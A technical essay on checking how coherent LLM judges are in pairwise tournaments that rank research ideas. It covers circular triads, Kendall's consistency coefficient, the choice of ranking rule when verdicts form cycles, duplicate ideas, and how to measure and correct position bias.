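A judge's preferences are *transitive* if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Language models often give different verdicts on the same pair when they judge it more than once, so the definition has to cover how often one idea beats another.

*Weak stochastic transitivity* means that if A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. *Strong stochastic transitivity* means that A beats C at least as often as the higher of the other two rates. The Bradley-Terry model implies both. It is also stricter than either, because the first two rates determine the third exactly. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time:

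| How often A beats C | Weak | Strong | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| 75% | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| 60% | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| 40% | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The last row is the most serious case because weak transitivity fails, so no ranking can agree with the judge's majority preference on every pair. In the two middle rows, A, B, C is still the right order for this judge, but the rating gaps will mispredict some win rates.

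### Counting circular triads

In 1940 the statistician Maurice Kendall and the psychologist Bernard Babington Smith used circular triads to measure how reliable a judge is. Their method needs a full round robin with one winner per pair.

The win counts alone give the number of circular triads. In an orderly triple, exactly one idea beats both of the others, while in a circular triad none does. An idea with *s* wins beats both others in *s*(*s* − 1)/2 triples, so adding up that figure for all the ideas gives the number of orderly triples. The rest are circular:

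*T* = *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 − Σ *s*(*s* − 1)/2

The largest possible number of circular triads is

*T*max = *n*(*n*² − 1)/24 for odd *n*, and *n*(*n*² − 4)/24 for even *n*

and the *coefficient of consistency* is

ζ = 1 − *T*/*T*max

It equals 1 if there are no circular triads and 0 if there are as many as possible.

Suppose five ideas finish with 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins. They form 10 triples, of which 6 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 8 are orderly and the other two are circular. Five ideas can have at most 5 × 24/24 = 5 circular triples, so the coefficient is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

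These win counts could arise if the ideas follow the order A, B, C, D, E except that E beats B. This upset creates both circular triads, B-C-E and B-D-E, and reversing it would raise the coefficient to 1. If C had beaten B instead, the two ideas would have swapped places in the order and there would be no circular triads. The coefficient therefore falls when ideas far apart in the order produce an upset, but a mistake between neighbours may not lower it. The coefficient also describes the whole pool, so an operator who needs only the best idea has a clear answer here despite the 0.6, because A won every match.

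### What a coin-flipping judge scores

Three coin tosses have eight equally likely outcomes for a triple, two of which are circular. A judge that flips coins therefore makes a quarter of all triples circular on average, whatever the size of the pool. The largest possible share of circular triples is 50% for five ideas and 32% for 12, and it approaches 25% as the pool grows. The average coefficient for a judge that flips coins is therefore 3/(*n* + 1) for an odd number of ideas and 3/(*n* + 2) for an even number.

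| Ideas | Triples | Most circular triads possible | Average ζ from coin flips | ζ if 5% of triples are circular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 56 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 220 | 70 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 1,140 | 330 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| 30 | 4,060 | 1,120 | 0.09 | 0.82 |

With five ideas, a coin-flipping judge averages a coefficient of 0.5. It scores 0.6 or better 47% of the time and produces a perfect order 12% of the time, so a good score on five ideas is almost no evidence in a judge's favor. The share of circular triples is easier to compare across pools, because its chance level is always 25%. In the example above, the share was 20%, which is close to chance, although the coefficient of 0.6 looks much more reassuring.

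A judge that follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly will still produce some circular triads by chance, so a circular triad doesn't prove that the judge's underlying preferences are circular. If three ideas are spaced 100 rating points apart, their verdicts form a circular triad about 20% of the time, close to the 25% expected from coin flips. The rate falls to about 10% at a spacing of 200 points and under 2% at 400. The same judge will therefore look less coherent on a shortlist of similar ideas than on a mixed pool.

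### Consistency within a run and agreement between runs

A judge can also give verdicts that fit one order in one run and a different order in the next. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) treats consistency within a run and agreement between runs separately. In one of its two extreme cases, a judge picks a random order for each run and answers accordingly, so its coefficient is always 1 even though its rankings are unrelated. In the other, the judge repeats the same contradictory verdicts in every run, which gives it a low coefficient but the same ranking each time.

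Kendall's tau measures agreement between runs as the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones.

The researchers tested three small open models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained on its R1 model's output. The models judged which of two households seeking homeless services was more vulnerable, or which of two emergency patients to see first. The household data came from assessments of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people in St. Louis. The patient data came from 500 visits to a Boston hospital. Each model ranked each group twice, using a different random 40% of the pairs each time.

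Because most triples were incomplete, the researchers took the share of circular triads among the complete ones and converted it into a coefficient. (Their printed formula for this share divides by the number of pairs. The correct denominator, which their wording and later algebra use, is the number of triples.)

| | Llama: ζ, tau | DeepSeek: ζ, tau | Qwen: ζ, tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young people | 0.92, 0.92 | 0.85, 0.89 | 0.84, 0.92 |
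| Families | 0.87, 0.88 | 0.82, 0.88 | 0.79, 0.93 |
| Emergency patients | 0.90, 0.89 | 0.84, 0.90 | 0.82, 0.90 |

Llama had the highest coefficient on all four data sets and Qwen had the highest agreement between runs, so an operator who checked only one measure would have chosen a model based on which measure it was. Some of these leads mean little. On the emergency patients, the three values of tau all lie between 0.895 and 0.897, and each comes from a single pair of runs. The gap on families, 0.93 against 0.88, is more convincing.

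In pools this large, the coefficient is close to 1 minus four times the share of circular triples, so the scores mean that between 2% and 5% of triples are circular.

Pokharel and colleagues also proved that the coefficient approaches 1 as the pool grows if the judge follows a Bradley-Terry model in which neighbouring items are always the same distance apart. Nearly all circular triads then come from close neighbours, so their number grows in proportion to the pool size *n*, while the maximum possible number grows with the cube of *n*. On the real data, the coefficient levelled off instead, and the share of triads that were circular stayed about the same from small subsets to the full pool. They concluded that the noise in the models' verdicts doesn't have the structure that Bradley-Terry assumes.

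The experiment can't support that conclusion. The smaller pools were random subsets of the larger ones, and a random subset has, on average, the same share of circular triples as the full pool, whatever process produced the verdicts. The theoretical rise also depends on the fixed spacing, which makes a pool of 700 items cover ten times the range of a pool of 70. New research ideas from the same model would mostly fall within the range of the old ones, so even a perfect Bradley-Terry judge would produce a roughly constant share. The flat line is still useful, because it means an operator can estimate the share for a large pool from a small random sample.

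Agreement between runs, by contrast, improves with more comparisons. In a simulation of 30 items spaced about 52 rating points apart, the estimated coefficient stayed near 0.86 however many pairs the researchers sampled. Tau between runs rose from about 0.55 with a fifth of the pairs to 1 with all of them, when both runs contained the same verdicts.

The researchers therefore advise collecting more comparisons if the coefficient is high but agreement is low, which is sensible. They also say that no amount of extra data will fix the problem if the coefficient is low. This goes too far, because random noise also creates circular triads, and more verdicts average out noise. In their own simulations with the coefficient held at 0.5, tau rose from about 0.55 with 20 items to 0.79 with 100, because each item took part in more comparisons.

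### Close pairs and position bias

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of these contradictions. Their judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, compared models' answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday requests. Each judge saw each pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the probabilities it gave to each answer. They counted averages between 47.5% and 52.5% as ties. They also counted some patterns with ties as contradictions, such as when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C.

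The test used trios of models that were either far apart or close in quality. The table shows the percentage of instructions with contradictory preferences, first with near-ties counted as ties and then with every preference counted as a win or a loss.

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo: with ties, without | GPT-3.5-Turbo: with ties, without |
|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 3.98, 0.25 | 21.37, 1.12 |
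| One far ahead of two close ones | 5.96, 1.24 | 22.48, 0.25 |
| Two close ones far ahead of one | 3.98, 0.99 | 22.86, 1.86 |
| All close | 8.45, 2.86 | 20.87, 1.99 |

GPT-4-Turbo gave contradictory verdicts about twice as often when all three models were closely matched as when they were far apart, or more than ten times as often if ties are excluded. One would expect this pattern from noise, but it would also appear if the judge changed criteria when two answers were hard to tell apart.

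GPT-3.5-Turbo looks much worse than GPT-4-Turbo with ties and about as good without them. Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo could hardly tell the answers apart, and that other fixed biases, such as favoring longer answers, decided its preferences after they averaged out position bias. A fixed bias produces a consistent order, so a weak judge can have very few circular triads.

Position bias is another cause of contradictions. When all three models were close, there were 217 instructions out of 805 on which GPT-4-Turbo kept the same preference for every pair after the answers swapped places. Only one of those 217 had a contradiction, compared with 67 of the other 588. Part of that difference may arise because close answers make a judge both easier to sway by position and more likely to contradict itself. Better evidence that position itself plays a part is that averaging the two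 orders cut GPT-4-Turbo's contradictions by 17% to 44% compared with using one random order, though the cut was smallest for the closest trio.

Asking the judge to reason before answering raised the number of instructions with stable preferences from 217 to 301, but also raised the number with contradictions from 68 to 153. A checklist of questions about each answer made almost no difference, with contradictions on 64 instructions. The effect of reasoning first is another reason to test Co-Scientist's debate-based verdicts separately from its single-turn ones.

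Averaging over all 805 instructions removed every circular triad among the 20 models, but small departures from Bradley-Terry remained. GPT-4-Turbo, as judge, rated its own answers level with GPT-4o's and preferred GPT-4o's to Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, its own answers should therefore also have beaten Claude's 68% of the time. The actual figure was 72%, which satisfies both weak and strong transitivity. Averaging helps an idea tournament much less because each idea has only one text, so the tournament's verdicts are more like those on a single instruction.

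These results also count against saving comparisons by matching every idea only with the same reference idea. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the reference, only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 lists. Such a schedule contains no complete triples, so the operator could not detect this problem from its verdicts.

Averages over many pools can also hide individual pools with inconsistent verdicts. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 news articles. When the models judged coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples were circular, depending on the judge, yet between a third and a half of the articles had at least one circular triple. For one article, 17 of Mistral Small's 56 triples were circular, which gives a coefficient of 0.15, half the average for coin flips. Consistent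 verdicts on one set of ideas are therefore weak evidence that a judge will be consistent on the next.

Percentages from different studies can also measure different things. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 67.96% for the model Qwen2.5-Max, but this is the share of answers that belong to circular groups of any length, with a tie recorded wherever the two orders disagreed. In the five-idea example above, B beats C, C beats D, D beats E, and E beats B, so 80% of the ideas belong to a circular group, though only 20% of the triples are circular.

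### Hodge decomposition

The coefficient of consistency treats narrow and overwhelming preferences alike. The Hodge decomposition can take the strength of each preference into account if the operator knows it, for example from the probability that the judge gave to each answer. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) brought the method from geometry to ranking in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*.

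If every idea has a fixed score, the score differences along any path that returns to its starting idea must sum to zero. Suppose the judge prefers A to B by 2 units, B to C by 3, and A to C by only 2. The differences from A to B to C and back to A sum to 2 + 3 − 2 = 3, so no set of fixed scores can fit all three verdicts. Jiang and colleagues call this sum the *curl* of the triple.

The decomposition finds the heights that best fit the preferences and separates out the remainder. Here the best heights put A 1 unit above B, and B 2 units above C. The remainder is a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 1 unit. The squares of the original preferences sum to 17, of which the heights account for 14 and the circle 3, so 18% of the total is circular. The heights come from an ordinary least-squares fit, which takes a computer almost no time for a few hundred ideas.

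When the schedule skips some pairs, the circular remainder can have a second part, the *harmonic* part, made of loops of more than three ideas. For example, suppose six ideas are compared only in a ring, where each beats the next and the last beats the first. These verdicts can't fit a single order, but checking triples would miss the contradiction because no three ideas have all been compared with one another. A full round robin has no harmonic part, and any longer loop of wins in it includes three ideas that form a circular triad, so checking triples is enough.

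Jiang and colleagues suggest that if most of the inconsistency lies in loops of three, the ranking is roughly right overall but unreliable among close neighbours. This inference fails for a full round robin, where all the inconsistency lies in loops of three even when it comes from the bottom idea beating the top one.

The method also works poorly on plain wins and losses. If A beats B and B beats C, each by 1 unit, A should beat C by 2, but a plain win counts as only 1. Every orderly triple therefore has a curl of 1, and every circular triad has a curl of 3. Even with twelve ideas in perfect order, the method would leave 28% of the total unexplained. The coefficient of consistency is the better measure for such verdicts.

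### A test on a dozen ideas

Some tournaments already contain enough data for the test. Robin compared 300 random pairs among 30 drugs, which includes all three pairs for about 1,330 of the 4,060 possible triples. Its operators can therefore estimate the share of circular triads without calling the judge again. Swiss schedules complete very few triples, and their pairings depend on earlier results, so those triples are not a random sample.

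For a Swiss or adaptive tournament, the operator can run a round robin on 12 ideas and have the judge compare each pair in both orders. The 66 pairs require 132 verdicts, about a quarter of the Stanford agent's 500 comparisons for a pool of 200 ideas. They cover all 220 possible groups of three.

1. Draw the 12 ideas at random from the whole pool, and use the same judge, prompt and settings as in the tournament.
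2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide which idea the judge sees first. These 66 verdicts form the first table.
3. Have the judge compare every pair again in the opposite order to form the second table.
4. Count the wins in each table, and compute the number of circular triads and the coefficient.
5. Compute Kendall's tau between the two rankings.
6. List the circular triads that appear in both tables and run in the same direction.

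The coin toss in the second step keeps a bias toward the idea shown first from being mistaken for consistency. Without it, a program that loops through a numbered list will usually show the lower-numbered idea first. A judge that always picked the idea shown first would then rank the ideas by number, with no circular triads, and score a perfect 1. With coin tosses, the same judge would score about 0.21, the same as random verdicts.

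A coin-flipping judge produces 55 circular triads among 12 ideas on average, with a standard deviation of 6.4. If either table has more than about 40, there is little evidence that the judge is following any order. If 2% to 5% of triples were circular, as in the study by Pokharel and colleagues, a table would have 4 to 11 circular triads and a coefficient of 0.94 to 0.84. Position bias and noise can each produce a low tau between the tables, so the operator needs to look more closely before attributing it to either.

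The last step helps separate chance from circular preferences. If the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model and its verdicts are independent, the chance that three given ideas form a circle in a given direction is at most one in eight, the value for three equal ideas. If half the circular triads in the first table return in the second, chance is a poor explanation. The operator should first check that they don't all come from one odd verdict, as both circular triads did in the five-idea example. Circles that persist across several pairs won't disappear with more verdicts, so the operator needs a ranking rule that can handle them.

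Twelve ideas are a small sample. Testing a second random dozen would take another 132 verdicts and show how much the result depends on which ideas were drawn. Computing the coefficient for the finalists is also useful if they have played a full round robin, because their order matters most. Their coefficient will probably be lower because they are closer in quality.

### Coherent and wrong

The test compares the judge's verdicts only with one another, so a judge can pass it and still be wrong. In the study by Gupta and Kumar, an average of 4.1% of Mistral Small's triples were circular, which corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.89 for eight summaries. But when they used its verdicts to rank the eight systems that had written the summaries, its ranking agreed with the human one on only 15 of 28 pairs, and coin flips would have matched 14 on average. The other three judges matched between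 22 and 24, so a judge could largely recover the human ranking. Mistral Small did have the most circular triples of the four, but few operators would have rejected a judge for a rate of 4.1%.

Making a judge more coherent may not make it much more accurate. Yu and colleagues removed the verdicts that caused contradictions, about a fifth of the total, from a training set and trained a smaller judge on the rest. The share of answers in circular groups fell from 64.28% to 50.50%, but agreement with human evaluators rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

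The coefficient did predict accuracy well in the simulations by Pokharel and colleagues, where rankings from more consistent verdicts came closer to the true order. But random noise was their simulated judge's only source of error. A real judge can also consistently prefer something other than quality, and the stronger that preference, the fewer circular triads the judge will produce and the higher its coefficient will be.

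## Choosing a ranking rule when verdicts form cycles

Some circular triads, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, persist no matter how often an operator repeats the comparisons, and even a careful judge can produce them. Any ranking must then contradict some of the verdicts. The ranking rule determines which ones, so the choice of rule can affect which ideas reach the laboratory.

### How a careful judge produces a cycle

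Suppose a judge orders three ideas on each of three criteria and then prefers whichever of two ideas is better on more of them.

| Criterion | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | A | B | C |
| Feasibility | B | C | A |
| Impact | C | A | B |

Verdicts can form a cycle even when each criterion gives a clear order and the judge applies the same rule every time. For example, idea A can beat B on novelty and impact, while B beats C on novelty and feasibility, and C beats A on feasibility and impact.

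This is Condorcet's paradox, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785 with voters in place of criteria. In 1954 Kenneth May used it to explain why people's own preferences are often circular in experiments, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014). *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that when language-model judges reasoned step by step before comparing two texts, their verdicts were more accurate but also more often circular. Perhaps reasoning leads judges to use more criteria, which would fit May's explanation, but the result doesn't prove it.

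McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, showed that majorities can produce any pattern of pairwise wins. The proof adds two criteria for each pair in which A should beat B. One ranks A first, B second and the other ideas after them in some order. The other ranks those other ideas first, in reverse order, followed by A and then B. Both criteria rank A above B, and they cancel out on every other pair. Repeating this for all 66 pairs among 12 ideas takes 132 criteria. Later proofs need far fewer, but Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, in *Tournament Solutions*, note that no fixed number of criteria is enough for every pattern in every pool.

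A low coefficient of consistency is therefore not enough to show that a judge is careless, because orderly criteria could produce any set of verdicts. Giving the criteria unequal votes does little to change this. With weights of 40%, 35% and 25%, any two criteria still outvote the third, so A, B and C form the same cycle. *Social Indeterminacy* (Kalai, 2004) extended McGarvey's theorem to many rules with unequal votes, provided that no single voter has too much power.

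### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could do better than majority voting. His theorem concerns rules that take several rankings of the same options, with ties allowed, and combine them into one. With criteria in place of voters, it sets five conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings.
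- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if every criterion puts A above B, so does the result.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no criterion whose strict preferences the result always follows, whatever the other criteria prefer.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the order of A and B in the result depends only on how each criterion orders A and B.

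If there are more than two ideas and a finite number of criteria, no rule meets all five conditions.

Majority voting fails the social ordering condition because it can produce cycles. Giving one criterion more than half the weight removes the cycles but makes that criterion a dictator. The Borda count, which awards points for each position in a ranking, fails the independence condition. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one ranking is A, B, C, D and two are B, A, C, D. With four points for first place and one for last, B leads A by 11 to 10. If B drops from second to last in the first ranking, A leads by 10 to 9, although all three rankings still place A and B in the same order relative to each other.

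The theorem applies when an operator combines rankings by several criteria, or by several judges, and uses only the order of the ideas. Some philosophers doubt that it applies to criteria. Susan Hurley argued that a moral criterion, unlike a voter, can rank given options in only one way, so a rule needn't handle every combination of rankings. But an operator usually chooses the rule before the ideas exist, without knowing how the criteria will order them. Arrow justified the first condition in the same way.

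The theorem doesn't condemn a judge who weighs the criteria on a common scale. The scores below give the same three orders as before.

| Idea | Novelty | Feasibility | Impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 5 | 19 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 9 | 20 |

The totals rank the ideas C, B, A. Verdicts that come from comparing totals can't form a cycle, because each idea has the same total against every opponent.

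Adding scores across criteria works only if a point of novelty is worth the same amount of feasibility in every comparison, and if that exchange rate is the right one. If novelty counts double, the totals become 27, 25 and 24, and the order reverses to A, B, C. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measuring the strength of each person's preferences doesn't avoid Arrow's impossibility theorem unless those measurements are comparable between people. The same holds for scores on different criteria. The exchange rate can't be observed directly when a judge only names a winner, but a cycle that persists when the comparisons are repeated suggests that the rate changes from pair to pair or doesn't exist.

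### Five rules on one set of verdicts

Suppose four ideas meet in a full round robin. P beats Q and R, Q beats R and S, R beats S, and S beats P. Brandt and colleagues use this pattern to show how rules differ. Five rules are worth comparing on it:

- Copeland's rule counts the opponents that an idea beats in most of their verdicts.
- Borda's rule takes the idea's average share of verdicts won against each opponent.
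- Kemeny's rule finds the order that contradicts the fewest verdicts.
- Rank Centrality uses a random walk. From the current idea, pick a random opponent and one of the verdicts between them, and move to the opponent if it won. The idea's score is the share of time the walk spends on it in the long run, as *Rank Centrality* (2012) defines it.
- Bradley-Terry fits one score per idea to all the verdicts.

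A single verdict per pair can't show the judge's margin, so the last column uses ten hypothetical verdicts per pair, with the same majority winners. P beats Q by 6 to 4 and R by 7 to 3, Q beats both R and S by 8 to 2, R beats S by 6 to 4, and S beats P by 8 to 2.

| Rule | One verdict per pair | Ten verdicts per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | P and Q tie, then R and S tie | P and Q tie, then R and S tie |
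| Borda | P and Q tie, then R and S tie | Q, P, S, R |
| Bradley-Terry | P and Q tie, then R and S tie | Q, P, S, R |
| Rank Centrality | P, Q, S, R | Q, P, S, R |
| Kemeny | P, Q, R, S | Q, S, P, R |

In the first column, Rank Centrality places S above R because S beat P, which is strong. Kemeny places S last because the order P, Q, R, S contradicts only one verdict, S's win over P. With ten verdicts per pair, S beats P by 8 to 2, so ranking P above S would contradict eight verdicts. Kemeny instead goes against the two narrow results, P over Q and R over S. The resulting order contradicts 21 of the 60 verdicts, and the next-best order contradicts 23.

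Rule names vary between papers and software. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) uses "Copeland" for a count of all comparisons won, which is closer to Borda's rule as defined here. Preprocessing can also change the rule without anyone noticing. An operator who reduces the ten verdicts on each pair to a majority winner and then fits Bradley-Terry gets Copeland's ranking, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. In this example, that would discard Q's lead.

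The choice of ranking rule matters little when the verdicts differ from a single order only by random noise. *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking* (2017) finds that Rank Centrality and a penalised Bradley-Terry fit are, in theory, equally good at picking the best items. Pokharel and colleagues simulated round robins of 50 items and found that Rank Centrality, Bradley-Terry and a count of wins were almost equally accurate. But both results depend on the Bradley-Terry model being true, so they offer little guidance on cycles that come from conflicting criteria.

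If one idea is unbeaten, a plain Rank Centrality walk never leaves it, so every other idea scores zero. Pokharel and colleagues fixed this by adding a 1% chance of jumping to a random item at each step. Kemeny's rule is hard to compute for large pools, and *Voting with the Graph* (2025) uses an approximation when applying it to AI preferences. An exact method is feasible for a shortlist, because 20 ideas require working through only about a million subsets.

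### Why Bradley-Terry follows the win count

Borda and Bradley-Terry agree in both columns, as they always do in a complete round robin, because the Bradley-Terry fit matches each idea's expected wins to its actual wins. If A has a higher fitted score than B, the model gives A a better chance than B against every other opponent, and a better than even chance against B. A therefore has more expected wins than B, and so more actual wins.

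The argument holds only if A and B face the same opponents equally often. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the result still holds with the small penalty that keeps scores finite.

A Bradley-Terry fit to a complete round robin therefore doesn't treat cycles specially, and it gives A, B and C in the three-way cycle equal scores, as a count of wins would. Like the Borda count, it also favors compromise options. Halpern and colleagues explain that an option can do well under Borda by being acceptable against many others, while one that draws both strong support and strong opposition ranks lower. This is a drawback when an operator generates thousands of ideas to find a few exceptional ones. That operator should look at the ideas that win by wide margins on one criterion as well as at the overall ranking.

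### Reporting a set when no order is warranted

An accurate report of the three-way circle would group A, B and C together. The *top cycle* generalises this grouping as the smallest group of ideas whose members each beat every idea outside it. One can find it by starting with the idea that has the most wins, then repeatedly adding every idea that beats a member of the group until no more join.

Removing the top cycle and repeating the search on the remaining ideas sorts the pool into tiers, which are the circular groups that Yu and colleagues counted. For example, if each of five ideas beats those after it in the order A, B, C, D, E, except that E beats B, the first tier is A alone and the second contains the other four. Every idea in a higher tier beats every idea in a lower one, so the tier order contradicts no verdict.

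But tiers can be very large. A single win by the last idea over the first puts the whole pool into one tier, as S's win over P does here. The operator should therefore use the majority of several verdicts on each pair, so that one stray verdict can't merge two tiers. The top cycle can also contain an idea that another idea beats on every criterion.

The *uncovered set* is smaller. It leaves out an idea if some other idea beats it and everything that it beats. Q beats both R and S, and S is the only idea R beats, so R drops out and P, Q and S remain. Brandt and colleagues report that this set never includes an idea that is worse than another on every criterion, provided the verdicts follow the majority of criteria.

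### How duplicates change the ranking

In the three-way cycle, A, B and C each have one win. Suppose the agent also wrote two slightly reworded versions of C. B beats all three versions of C, and all three beat A. B's wins rise from one to three, while A still has one. B now ranks above A, although A beat B and no verdict among the original three ideas has changed.

If each of the three versions of C beats one of the other two, a Bradley-Terry fit puts B about 316 points above A and predicts that B would beat A 86% of the time. Rank Centrality does not prevent this, because B's share of the walk rises from a third to three sevenths and A's falls from a third to one seventh. Kemeny's rule also puts B first, since overruling A's single win over B now breaks the cycle among A, B and C with the fewest reversals.

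Copies of C help the ideas that beat C and hurt the ideas that lose to it. If the agent had written extra versions of A instead, C would have risen. The ranking therefore depends partly on which themes the agent tends to repeat. This problem arises only when the verdicts don't all fit a single order, because otherwise copies of an idea change the win counts but not the order of the other ideas.

Voting theorists call such copies *clones*. Under Nicolaus Tideman's strict 1987 definition, two options are clones if every voter ranks them the same way against any third option. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) recommends looking for rules whose outcome doesn't change when someone adds a clone. Procaccia and colleagues proved that the usual penalised Bradley-Terry fit isn't robust to near-copies, even when the data contain the exact win rates,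 so collecting more verdicts won't make it robust.

They also built a demonstration in which GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of reader who valued food, art and romance differently. The fitted scores were highest for romance on the original descriptions, but highest for art after near-copies were added. They designed the case to show the effect, so it doesn't show how common the effect is. But idea generators do repeat themselves heavily, as the Stanford agent did.

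A filter like that agent's should run before the ranking. The operator can then group the remaining ideas by similarity, enter one version from each group in the tournament, and compare the others in the group only if that version does well. If all the versions have already played, the operator can weight them instead. Procaccia and colleagues give each item less weight the closer it is to others, and with this weighting the added copies barely changed their fitted scores.

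A simple version of this counts each idea's results against a group of copies as a single match and ignores matches within the group. In the example, each version of C then counts as a third of an opponent, so A and B each have one win and one loss, and the cycle is a tie again.

However, similar text doesn't make two proposals clones in the voting sense. They may share most of their words but differ in the one step that makes one of them workable, so a strict similarity filter can discard the better version. Matching records don't prove duplication either, because when the verdicts contain no cycles, neighbours in the ranking always have the same results against every other proposal. Merging two proposals is safest when their texts are similar and their records match.

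### Separate criteria, tiers and a test of the shortlist

Asking for one overall verdict per comparison requires the fewest verdicts and is good enough for cutting down a large pool, provided that the prompt states how to trade one criterion against another. For the finalists, a separate tournament for each criterion is worth the extra verdicts. With twelve ideas, three criteria and both presentation orders, separate tournaments require 396 verdicts, compared with 132 for a single tournament with overall verdicts.

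If the separate results give a clear order on each criterion, and those orders conflict as in the first table, a persistent cycle reflects a real trade-off that a scientist should resolve. If the verdicts on a single criterion also form a cycle, the judge is probably noisy or is applying different standards to different pairs.

Adding up the ratings from the separate tournaments is unsafe. A rating gap on novelty measures how reliably the judge tells the ideas apart, which may have little to do with how much more novel one of them is. The sum would therefore give most weight to the criterion on which the judge separates ideas most reliably. It is usually better to apply a minimum standard on one criterion, such as feasibility, and rank the remaining ideas by impact, or to give the scientist all three lists.

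If a cycle reappears when the judge sees each pair in the opposite order, it makes sense to put its ideas in the same tier. Such cycles are most likely among the finalists, since Xu and colleagues found more contradictions when the competitors were close in quality. Within a tier, listing the ideas alphabetically is better than ranking them, because readers would take the ranking seriously.

The operator can test a shortlist by applying several rules to the saved verdicts, which takes no further calls to the judge. The operator should still choose the main rule in advance, so that nobody can pick the one that favours a preferred idea. Suppose a laboratory has room for two of four ideas, P, Q, R and S, and the judge has given ten verdicts on each pair. Q makes the top two under every rule. P takes the other place under four of the rules, but S takes it under Kemeny's.

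An equally easy check is to leave out each low-ranked idea in turn and recount the wins. With R in the pool, P has 15 wins and S has 14. Without R, S has 10 and P has 8, so P's place on the shortlist depends on R, which nobody plans to test. The verdicts support choosing Q, and the laboratory can decide between P and S on cost or safety.

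## Measuring and removing the effect of presentation order and length

A judge always reads one idea before the other, and one of the two texts is usually longer or more polished. Order has nothing to do with merit, and an operator can isolate its effect by swapping the two ideas without changing their text. Length is harder to correct for because a longer proposal is sometimes better.

### The order-swap test

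The judge compares each pair twice with the same prompt, once in each order. Either the same idea wins both times, or the first place wins both times, or the second place does. Two numbers summarise the results:

- *Order consistency* is the share of pairs in which the same idea wins in both orders.
- *Net lean* is the share of pairs that the first place wins twice, minus the share that the second place wins twice.

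The coherence test on 12 ideas covers 66 pairs in both orders, so it already supplies the data needed to measure the effect of order. If the same idea wins both times in 48 pairs, whichever idea is shown first wins both times in 4, and whichever is shown second wins both times in 14, then order consistency is 73% and the net lean is 15 percentage points toward the second position. A judge that always picked the first idea would have a consistency of zero and a lean of 100 points toward the first position, while one that chose at random would average 50% consistency and no lean.

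Low consistency alone doesn't prove position bias, because random error also changes verdicts. Robin's judge gave the same answer to identical comparisons only 88% of the time, so order consistency near 88% would be normal for that judge even without position bias. An operator can measure this rate for their own judge by repeating a few dozen comparisons in the same order. The net lean is better evidence of bias, since random error favours neither position. In the example, 18 pairs split 14 to 4, and 18 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 3% of the time.

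Ties can inflate a judge's measured consistency. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reasonably counts two ties on the same pair as consistent, but a judge that always answered "tie" would then score 100% without ranking anything. The share of pairs with a clear winner should therefore be reported alongside consistency. When four judges in the same study had to choose a winner, swapping the order changed their choice on 24% to 53% of 1,200 pairs of summaries.

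### Adding an order term to the ratings

The Bradley-Terry model can include position bias as a head start of *h* rating points for whichever idea comes first:

P(first idea wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*R*first − *R*second + *h*)/400))

A negative *h* means the second position has the advantage. Davidson and Beaver added order effects to the model in 1977, according to *DIAL* (2026), a method for correcting language-model judges using a limited number of human comparisons.

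Any logistic regression program can fit this version. Each verdict is one row, and each idea has a column that contains 1 if the idea came first, −1 if it came second and 0 if it wasn't in the match. The outcome is whether the first idea won. The constant, which most programs include by default, is the order term. Multiplying it by 174 converts it to rating points.

An operator who has run the swap test can also estimate *h* by hand. If the two ideas are *g* points apart, the odds of a win for the first place are 10^((*g* + *h*)/400) in one order and 10^((−*g* + *h*)/400) in the other. Multiplying them gives the odds of two first-place wins against two second-place wins. The gap *g* cancels, which leaves

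*h* = 200 × log10(pairs the first place won twice / pairs the second place won twice)

With 4 and 14 pairs, *h* is −109, which means the item shown second would win 65% of evenly matched comparisons. The 95% interval for its advantage is wide, from about 12 to 205 points, because the calculation uses only 18 pairs. The formula assumes that the two verdicts on a pair are independent and that the head start is the same for every pair.

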